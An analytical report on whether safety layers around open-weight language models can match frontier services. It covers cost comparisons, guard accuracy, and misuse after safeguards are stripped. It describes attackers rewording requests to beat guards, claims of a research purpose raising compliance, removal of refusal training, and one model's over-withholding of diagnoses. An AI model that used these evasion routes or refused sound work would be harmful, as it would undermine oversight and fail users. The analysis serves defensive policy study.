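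A guard that checks the same request has to resolve the same ambiguity, so the deployer needs one with the judgement that the main model lacks. Naik and colleagues solved this by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard. Their results are encouraging for a bank willing to pay for a proprietary guard, but they provide little evidence about an entirely open-weight system.

Blocking an answer does not fix every failure. If a model flatters a customer who has a bad investment idea, deleting the answer does not give the customer honest advice. A critic can send the answer back for revision, but the same model has to rewrite it. In Gringras's tests, 33.8% of the bare models' answers were free of sycophancy, and the critic raised that share by only 2.1 percentage points.

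The effect of instructions also depends on how well the model applies them. When Afrasyab tested the medical prompt on cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 recognized when it had enough evidence, and its share barely fell, but Gemini 3.5 Flash withheld diagnoses far too often, and its share fell by 58 points.

Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In a small test with seven attacks, Lin and colleagues added a general safety reminder to the prompt. The estimated probability of staying safe rose from 0.42 to 0.91 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but fell from 0.40 to 0.33 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A bank therefore can't assume that a layer will work on its model just because it worked on another.

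### The case for parity and the case against

One argument that a safety layer can close the gap is that the gap on text is already small. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety testing toolkit, gives closed models an average score of 0.726 across its text benchmarks and open models 0.716, so a layer would have to make up only 0.01. The gap is wider on tasks that involve images.

The better argument is that specialised systems can block more requests than general-purpose ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can't block every unusual request because they have to serve novelists, chemists and security researchers. A bank can restrict its model to banking, limit its tools and write instructions against the attacks it expects. In Lin and colleagues' test, an instruction written to resist planted commands raised Llama 3.1 8B's probability of staying safe from 0.40 to 0.83, slightly above the bare 70-billion-parameter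 version's 0.81. If most of the bank's users are honest employees, such a system could plausibly be as safe in practice as a general-purpose frontier service, as long as the bank keeps the layer switched on.

The case against parity is strongest when attackers are determined, because they can try repeatedly and reword their requests, as Hossain and colleagues did to defeat their own layer. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) also tested an existing guard, Llama Guard 3, on partial records of agents' actions and found that it caught only 73.5% of the unsafe ones. Guards that catch more tend to block more harmless content, a trade-off that *TRACE* also found in the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the robustness of safeguards is still difficult to evaluate, which leaves their effectiveness against real attacks uncertain.

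Frontier providers can also add any layer that a bank can, and their models start out safer. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 5.7 points from Naik and colleagues' guardrails, more than GPT-5.2 Pro gained and close to DeepSeek's 7.7. A layer that helps an open-weight model will narrow the gap only if it helps the frontier model less. That may happen often, because a weaker model has more errors to correct, but the bank would have to check.

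The evidence suggests that an open-weight model with a safety layer could plausibly be as safe as a frontier model in a specialised system with mostly honest users, and against harms that fixed rules can prevent. It does not support a general claim that such a model is as safe as the best frontier services. No newer published test seems to compare a current open-weight model behind a full safety layer with a current frontier service under adaptive attack, though a limited search could have missed one.

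A test of whether a safety layer makes an open-weight model match a frontier model would need at least three systems: the open-weight model with the safety layer, the same model without it, and the public frontier service. Attackers would get the same time and budget against each system and could adapt to what they saw. Testers would also send each system the same harmless requests. A bank that wants to choose between two products could run this test itself.

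## What a protected open-weight system costs and who gains access

A protected open-weight system can cost less than a frontier service, but the saving is smaller than the difference in model prices. For a small deployer, an open-weight guard model is cheap to run, but paying staff to tune it, review what it blocks and maintain it is a larger expense.

### Prices without the safety layer

Providers charge by the token, or word fragment, and usually charge more for output (the text a model generates) than for input (the text it processes). The table gives list prices from late 2026 in dollars per million tokens.

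| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 |

The OpenAI prices come from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, and Ergo's price on Amazon's own cloud comes from Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Cheap U.S. Contender in Amazon Ergo*. The other prices are from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site.

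Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol but seems to be weaker. On the fifth version of the Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests from Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi scored 46, while GPT-6.2's equally priced predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 55. Kimi's score depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 on an earlier version of the index, days before the fifth came out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs less than a tenth as much as Kimi or GPT-6.2 Sol, but scored 32 on the fifth version.

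Two broader comparisons together suggest that open-weight models are cheap mainly because many of them are less capable. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, finds that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, without adjusting for capability. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), from the software company Village, reports that an open-weight model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets in October, down from 41% in June, but this measure ignores models that come a close second. Less capable models are fine for a deployer with simple tasks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. It also reports that the five most-used models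 on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese and open-weight.

List prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models use very different numbers of tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, but on Artificial Analysis's index it cost about eight times as much per task ($10.04 against $1.27).

AISI's cyber tests get closer to a like-for-like comparison. A simulated attack lasting 100 million tokens cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far through the simulated network, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek.

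Even these figures may make the open-weight models look cheaper than they are, because they leave out any task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other companies. A deployer that does not want to send data to a Chinese developer would also have to use another company, and might pay more than the advertised price. The open-weight figures also leave out the cost of a safety layer.

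### What the checks add

Artificial Analysis calls a guard model "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost without adding anything the user asked for. An input check can run while the main model starts work, so the user may not notice the delay, but an output check may have to hold the answer back until the model finishes it. At 80 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes about 12 seconds, so a user who could otherwise start reading almost at once has to wait that long, plus the time the guard takes.

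Artificial Analysis, in partnership with Nvidia, timed guards on 450 prompts. It ran almost all the guards on B200-class processors, which are expensive data-centre chips, sent one request at a time, and measured the delay on the same machine. A small deployer with cheaper hardware, several users at once and requests travelling over a network should expect longer delays. The test covered checks on prompts but not on answers. It also did not report the guards' cost, which Artificial Analysis thinks future tests should include.

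The computation a guard adds is easy to underestimate because the guard can read more text than the main model does. If it checks a 2,000-token request, then checks that request again with a 1,000-token answer, it reads 5,000 tokens in total. Checking both in a single call reduces this to 3,000, but by then the main model has already processed requests that the guard would have blocked.

### A charity with 100,000 requests a month

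Suppose a legal-advice charity receives 100,000 requests a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including any reasoning. The main model processes 200 million input tokens and generates 100 million output tokens. At list prices, this costs $1,400 a month with either GPT-6.2 Sol or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and $90 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The guard processes 500 million tokens a month. If an inference host charges $0.20 per million tokens for a small guard model, the two checks cost $100 a month, slightly more than DeepSeek itself.

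The charity also needs staff time. If its guard and traffic are like the bank's in the earlier false-alarm calculation, the guard flags about 2,090 requests. At two minutes each, a person would need 70 hours to review them. Adding the second guard from that calculation would cut this to about six hours, at little extra cost because it checks only flagged requests. If the charity spends another 14 hours testing the layer, updating its rules and dealing with complaints, the total is 20 hours, or $1,000 at $50 an hour. With a frontier service, it might need five hours to look after its own application, because the provider's staff do the rest.

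The charity could also run a model in its own office. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, the open-weight Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $2,000 second-hand, and generates 60 to 100 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, 100 million tokens take about 350 hours. An office month has about 176 working hours, so the charity would need two cards for the average load, perhaps a third for busy periods and a fourth for the guard. This estimate is cautious, because each card would generate more tokens when serving several users at once. The four cards, plus $4,000 for the computers to run them, would cost $12,000, or about $330 a month over three years. Electricity might bring that to $400. Maintenance might take another ten hours of staff time.

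| Monthly cost | GPT-6.2 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hosted | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted | Qwen 3.5, in the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | $1,400 | $90 | $1,400 | $400, including the guard |
| Input and output checks | in the price | $100 | $100 | in the figure above |
| Staff time | $250 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $1,650 | $1,190 | $2,500 | $1,900 |

The model prices and the card's price and speed are real, and the other inputs are assumptions. Under them, DeepSeek costs 94% less than GPT-6.2 Sol without the safety layer and 28% less with it. Kimi costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol without the layer and about 50% more with it.

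The number of requests matters because much of the staff time is fixed. The charity has to test its layer whether it gets 10,000 requests or a million. With DeepSeek, it saves about $9 per 1,000 requests after paying for checks and reviews. It also needs nine extra hours of fixed staff time, which cost $450, so it breaks even at about 50,000 requests a month. A charity with fewer requests would pay less with GPT-6.2 Sol.

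The table also counts the frontier provider's filters as a substitute for the charity's own, but filters against weapons and hacking will not enforce a rule about client confidentiality. If the charity would put its own safety layer around either model, the layer's cost cancels out and DeepSeek saves the full $1,310.

The second assumption is that a cheap guard is good enough. In the office-task experiments, where guarded DeepSeek came closest to GPT-5.2 Pro, the guard was a proprietary Claude model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens, so processing 500 million tokens a month would cost $1,000 for input alone. The DeepSeek system would then cost at least $2,090 a month, more than GPT-6.2 Sol. A deployer can therefore have a large saving or a frontier-quality guard on every request, but probably not both. Sending only doubtful requests to the expensive guard would cost much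 less, but any harmful requests that the cheap guard passed would never reach it.

Frontier providers have an advantage because they can build one safety layer and spread the cost over all their customers. An inference host could do the same for open-weight models, which might help small deployers more than another free guard model would. Some licences add to the host's costs. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company selling access to Kimi needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it makes more than $20 million a year.

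### Who gains from control of the model

Organisations have the most to gain if a frontier service would not suit them at any price. A hospital or law firm may have to keep its records on its own machines, and AISI notes that a privately hosted open-weight model sends no data back to its developer. The developer also cannot change or withdraw the model, so the operator's safety layer stays around the same model it was tested with. With a proprietary service, the operator may have to repeat its tests after every update.

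An organisation that must keep data in house can't send requests to a Claude-based guard, so it can only use guards it can run itself. It must also secure the data itself, as Under30CEO points out. For some organisations, a cloud company's promise may be enough. Amazon says that its Bedrock service does not store what customers send to Ergo or what the model returns.

Legitimate users who are refused by frontier safeguards can also gain. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain why Hacktron, a company that looks for security flaws in software, tests open-weight models. They complain that Claude Fable blocks anything related to security, but they object more to hidden restrictions, because a model can stop working for a task without notice and leave the user guessing why.

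To see whether open-weight models could replace frontier ones, Pedhapati and colleagues tested each of eight models in Hacktron's own scaffold. The models searched the code of Fider, an open-source feedback app, for 15 flaws that its maintainers had since fixed. DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM-5.2 found seven, and Claude Opus 4.8 found six. The researchers suspect that Opus's guardrails hindered it, though they think it may also have dismissed real flaws it had found.

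A difference of one or two flaws, out of 15 in a single app, is not good evidence that any model is better. GPT-5.5 found 11 of the flaws, including a critical one that every open-weight model missed, so frontier safeguards do not block all defensive work. The stronger argument for open weights is that a security firm can write its own rules. For example, it could give a guard a written policy that allows exploit code only for systems on a list of consenting clients. Vetted access to a frontier model, which Anthropic offers with Mythos 5, solves the same problem for those who get approval, but a student or a two-person firm may find approval harder to get.

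### Who gains less

A deployer without technical staff can download a guard in minutes but may not notice that it blocks the wrong things. Many of the charity's clients will have legitimate questions about violence, drugs or threats because they need legal advice on them. A guard tuned to public test sets could well block these questions, and clients who get an unexplained refusal may leave. Someone has to read the logs to find these mistakes, and the 20 hours include time for this.

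Speakers of many languages have a further disadvantage because far fewer labelled examples exist for training guards in languages such as Amharic or Quechua than in English. Guards therefore probably miss more harm and raise more false alarms in those languages. Deployers can learn little about the size of this loss from English-only tests, such as the one by Harsh and colleagues.

A deployer can measure fairly easily how much protection a guard loses in another language. Suppose fluent speakers write 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in that language, and the guard catches 60% of the harmful ones. The true rate for requests like these is probably within about 7 points of 60%. If the same guard catches 90% in English, an attacker or a careless user would get harmful requests past it four times as often in the other language.

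Translating each request into English before checking it may help, but it adds another model and more delay, and slang and veiled threats often translate badly. With open weights, the deployer can train the guard further in its own language, which a closed filter does not allow. Labelling 14,000 examples, as many as the first Llama Guard needed, would take one person about 117 hours at 30 seconds each, which is feasible for a national health service but not for a village clinic.

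### Would restricting open weights reduce safety?

Who gains access also bears on whether governments should restrict open-weight models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction could make the world less safe. He starts from the concentration of computing power. By a count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI needs. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download and adapt an open-weight one.

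If governments restrict such models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects staff to use unapproved tools, institutions to depend more on foreign cloud services, and some users to turn to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. All of this would be harder to oversee than an open-weight model running in a known institution.

His premise about hardware holds for small models, since many organisations in poor countries can afford the $2,000 graphics card. Running a model without a graphics processor is much less practical. Gomes cites a test in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than any model discussed above, wrote 10 to 26 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. A 1,000-token answer would take about 40 to 100 seconds at that speed.

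The premise is false for the best open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so a deployer would need 59 of those 24-gigabyte cards just to hold them, which would cost about $118,000. Under30CEO expects most small teams to rent Ergo, which is less than half that size, rather than run it themselves. A ministry in a country without suitable data centres would also have to rent these models from abroad. It could switch between several hosts, which is better than depending on one company, but its data would still leave the country.

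Gomes is right that running a model has become much cheaper. He cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance between November 2022 and October 2024. But cheaper computing also lowers the price of proprietary services, and GPT-6.2 Sol now costs no more than Kimi. Gomes anticipates this objection and replies that cheap services replace dependence on hardware with dependence on a foreign platform, so his case is more about control than cost.

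The evidence that restricting open weights displaces demand is weaker, because it mostly concerns other restrictions. Gomes cites smugglers who evaded chip controls by moving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. He also cites a survey of 302 security leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff were using public AI tools their employers had banned. Those staff were presumably often using proprietary services with their own safeguards. If restrictions on open weights pushed people towards such services, AI use would become less private and more dependent on foreign companies, but not obviously less safe.

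Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly for extreme capabilities, but argues that without a supervised alternative the displacement may offset the benefit. He proposes building checks into AI chips so that authorities could verify how people use the chips. The first rules he suggests cover large training runs and the most capable models, so they would not apply to a 35-billion-parameter model on a second-hand gaming card.

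One possible compromise is to restrict only the largest and most dangerous weights. Places with the least computing power can run only small models themselves, so they would lose little directly. They would still lose the chance to rent the restricted models from competing hosts, and perhaps some of the smaller models that developers train on the outputs of larger ones.

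## Misuse when the user can remove the layer

An add-on safety layer can stop someone from misusing an open-weight model only while someone else runs the model for them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the layer. To limit misuse by these people, developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or withhold the weights, and governments can impose duties on companies that run large models for others.

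### Three people and one request

Suppose three people use the same open-weight model to seek a working exploit for a hospital's remote-access software. One is a bank employee using the bank's protected assistant, another is a customer of an inference host, and the third has downloaded the weights.

The bank employee can only send text to a system that the bank controls. In the earlier invented example, where the guard caught 90% of harmful requests, each attempt had a 4% chance of success and 15 attempts had a 46% chance. But the bank can also act on the guard's alarms. Suppose it closes an account at the third alarm. Each attempt succeeds (4%), sets off an alarm (90%) or gets an ordinary refusal (6%), after which the employee can try again. The chance of a success before the third alarm is

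1 − (0.90/0.94)³ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. An honest employee who sends 150 requests would also set off about three alarms if the guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, so someone has to review the alarms before closing an account.

A host can run a guard on every request, offer one as an option, or serve the model without one. A malicious customer will leave an optional guard off. If the guard is compulsory, the customer can look for another host that sells the same model without one. Protection against such customers is therefore only as good as the least careful host's. Even that host has the customer's payment details, though, and can keep logs and close the account.

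Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without installing the guard, so a guard that catches 99.9% of harmful requests gives no more protection against their misuse than one that catches 90%.

That leaves the refusal training in the weights, which people can also remove. Based on experiments with older models, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, estimate that removing it costs a few hundred dollars. Most attackers would not have to do this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that models with their safeguards removed circulate on the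 same public sites as the originals.

A model's size offers some protection, because few individuals can run one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, since one organisation with enough hardware could run the model with its safeguards removed and sell access to everyone else.

A developer still has reasons to publish a guard alongside the weights. Tse and colleagues, who work for Z.ai and the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, recommend it because it helps prevent accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives honest developers something to build on. A guard also helps after further training, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. A bank that adapts a model to its own documents, for example, may unknowingly make it less safe. That training doesn't affect a separate guard,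 which can still catch some of the harmful answers.

### What removing the safeguards adds

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure the safeguard-removal gap in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after removal. They work at FAR.AI, which also runs the leaderboard of jailbreaks against proprietary models.

Ideally, testers would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, which are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. For willingness, they used 1,111 openly harmful questions and recorded how often the model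 answered instead of refusing. They then multiplied the two:

*effective dangerous capability* = *accuracy* × *compliance rate*.

Suppose a model gets 70% of the multiple-choice questions right and complies with 10% of the harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safeguard-removal gap is the difference, 0.595.

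Suppose the bank adds a guard that blocks nine out of ten harmful answers. Effective dangerous capability falls from 0.07 to 0.007 for the bank employee, but stays at 0.665 for someone who has downloaded the same model and removed its safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. In both families, the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with size. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, though one 70-billion-parameter version complied much more often. With the safeguards removed, the models complied with up to 95% of these requests.

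The gap widens with model size mainly because larger models are more accurate. Under the formula, if removing the safeguards leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 for the smallest Llama and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 for the largest.

Ordinary safety tests, run only on the original models, would miss this increase in danger with size. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones refused well enough to offset their greater knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published and found no sign that any of the three had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

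The absolute scores are harder to interpret because guessing inflates them. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right. If it also complied with 95% of harmful requests, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.24, even though it would be useless to an attacker. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%. With this correction, the gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest instead of growing by about half, so the uncorrected figures probably understate how much the gap grows with model size.

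The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if it is not. The measure could also be too low. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), their shorter account of the work, notes that the toolkit includes only two removal methods and small datasets, which may not reveal everything a model can do. A test on which a 2024 model already scores 85% also leaves little room to measure newer models' progress.

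Hadley's article reports on stripped models that other people had published. His organisation sent prompts about terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. One stripped model complied with 89% of requests and another with 100%. Across the whole sample, models fully refused 57% of the time, so the average compliance rate was at most 43%.

The models with safeguards also did poorly. Their compliance rose from 17% to 42% when testers changed the stated purpose from causing harm to research, even though testers made only one attempt per prompt and used no jailbreaks. The gap between a stripped model and the original is therefore much smaller for an attacker who is willing to lie about their purpose.

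### GLM-5.2 and its missing refusals

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in SaferAI's test, so for some uses an attacker may have no safeguards to remove. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability on such tasks. If a model always complies, the safeguard-removal gap is zero and the model's effective dangerous capability equals its accuracy.

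For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so no provider's filter could affect the results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop exploits in ten long tasks without openly malicious wording. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones.

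GLM-5.2 does have refusal training, but whether it refuses a hacking request seems to depend more on the stated purpose than on the work itself. SaferAI's hacking tasks may have resembled CAISI's exploit tasks, which would explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Either way, someone who wants the hospital exploit could probably get GLM-5.2 to work on it by leaving out the reason, without removing any safeguards.

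It would not necessarily succeed. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds the model's hacking ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but less reliable. The model made some progress on open-ended research tasks but solved none.

The difference in refusals between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 matters most for the bank employee and for customers of careful hosts. It matters less for the downloader, because if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse as often as Opus, someone would probably soon have published a version with the refusals removed.

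### Marginal risk and the release of gpt-oss

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove their safeguards. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained one version, which could browse the web, on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on security competitions, in which the player has to break into a system to find hidden text.

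Both versions did worse than o3, a proprietary OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk in biology and hacking. OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards at the "High" level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

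This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. If an attacker can get the same help from an existing model, withholding a new one does not protect anyone. The method was well suited to the third person in the example because it measured what a determined downloader could achieve rather than what the model would refuse by default. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and an attacker might have found better training methods than its researchers did.

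The leading open-weight models of 2026 would not pass the comparison with o3. AISI found them to be only months behind closed models on hacking, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model far more capable than o3. A developer could still check whether its model falls below a "High" threshold with its safeguards removed, but it could no longer assume that a model somewhat behind the best closed model is below a dangerous level.

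The comparison with other open-weight models is also weaker for GLM-5.3. On CAISI's version of a browser-flaw benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. In Anthropic's tests on what appears to be the same set of flaws, GLM-5.3 built almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview. The two organisations scored the benchmark differently, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. But if both results are roughly right, GLM-5.3 advanced the open-weight frontier considerably within two months.

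Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports an even stronger result on another benchmark, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a warning by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that such open-weight models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites the joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 browser flaws. The best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which came out later and which Z.ai trained specifically on security tasks.

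Assessing marginal risk has a further weakness when many developers rely on it. Suppose each new open-weight model is 10% more capable than the last by some measure, and each developer decides that this increase adds little risk. After eight releases, capability has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although no single increase looked significant. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend.

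Open-weight models also have defensive uses, which have to be weighed against the risk of misuse. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences can protect many others. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

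So OpenAI's reasoning still seems right, but its conclusion about gpt-oss does not carry over to 2026 models. A developer has to repeat the worst-case test for each new model, and for hacking the result is likely to be less reassuring than it was for gpt-oss. There is much less evidence on biology. GLM-5.2's willingness to answer questions does not show that its answers would help anyone build a weapon, and CAISI's biology test did not check whether they were accurate.

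### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training and guards lower a model's compliance, which a downloader can raise again, whereas filtering the training data lowers the model's accuracy. If filtering cut the invented model's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.35, its effective dangerous capability after a user stripped the safeguards would be 0.35 × 0.95, or about 0.33, instead of 0.665. Much of that 0.33 would come from guessing, since chance alone produces 0.24.

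The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Tse and colleagues cite it among several studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that researchers patched after training, without performing worse on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

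Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so it is useful that they also report a case where filtering failed. In its worst-case study, OpenAI tried a form of filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that success depends on the details, and that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness.

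That helps explain why filtering suits biology. A developer can remove most of the material on dangerous pathogens without making a bank's assistant worse at its job. A pharmaceutical company would notice the loss, but it could use another model.

Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to recognise it and understand what an attacker could do with it, which is much of what the model needs to write an exploit. Removing this knowledge would probably make the model worse at programming and at defending against attacks. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can work here.

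Developers also may not want to filter out capabilities that can be misused. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A company that advertises this ability is unlikely to filter it out.

Even in biology, filtering limits only what the model has learned. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a document or through a search tool. An attacker would have to find that information first, which is an obstacle for a novice but much less of one for a trained biologist. Filtering also comes too late for models whose weights are already public.

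Some researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues find the results discouraging so far. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often just hide it, and other researchers have recovered it with very little effort. Hadley says that one of the most valuable unsolved problems in the field is how to build refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model, and that almost nobody seems to be funding this work at scale.

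### Releasing in stages

A developer can also decide whether and when to release the weights. Z.ai first had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, but Axios also reported the restricted access at the time.

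While the developer hosts the model, every user is in the bank employee's position, and the developer can still cancel the release of the weights if something goes wrong.

Staging also gives defenders time, but perhaps not enough. Suppose security partners take two weeks to find a flaw in the hospital's software, and the manufacturer and hospital take another eight weeks to fix it. If the developer publishes the weights after four weeks, the hospital remains exposed for six more. The same four-week delay might be long enough for a well-staffed software company.

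Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green-zone models get a full release, yellow-zone models get a staged or restricted release, and red-zone models are not released until a new evaluation clears them. The framework will protect people only if developers are prepared to put their own models in the red zone, so the most important question is whether they ever would. Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for proprietary ones, and say that evaluators should judge what a skilled attacker could turn the model into. Z.ai's involvement is notable because, according to The Next Web, the company had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

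Competition makes that harder. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing its weights. Toh and Jain would instead have regulators decide who may use which models, with the most capable weights unavailable for download. This would work only if the countries where developers are based agreed on the rules. If China or the United States did not, people elsewhere could still download the weights.

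A more modest step would be to require developers to test versions of their models with the safeguards removed and publish the results. Toh and Jain argue that tests of an original model reveal little about the versions people make from it. Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release, and says he knows of no developer that has published such a test for a major open-weight model. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes close. It measured what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards, though not how hard they were to remove. The first measurement is arguably more useful for deciding whether to release a model.

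### Duties on inference hosts

Because few people can run the largest models, the companies that host them are in a good position to prevent misuse. Hadley suggests that hosts check the customers who run stripped models at scale. Tse and colleagues also suggest that distribution platforms and downstream deployers check identities and monitor use, now that the original developer no longer controls access to the model.

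A rule that every host must run a guard would address the main problem with a host's customers, which is that they can switch to a host without one. The checks would also be cheap, at $0.0006 for a 2,000-token request and a 1,000-token answer combined, based on the $0.20 per million tokens assumed for the charity. The rule could make access to a large open-weight model much more like access to a proprietary service.

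But it would work poorly against customers who rent bare machines and install the model themselves. The cloud company might know that someone is using 60 graphics processors without knowing which model is running on them or what it is generating. To find out, it would have to inspect its customers' data, and many customers choose open weights to keep that data private. Identity checks on people who rent a lot of hardware would be less intrusive but would also give the company less information.

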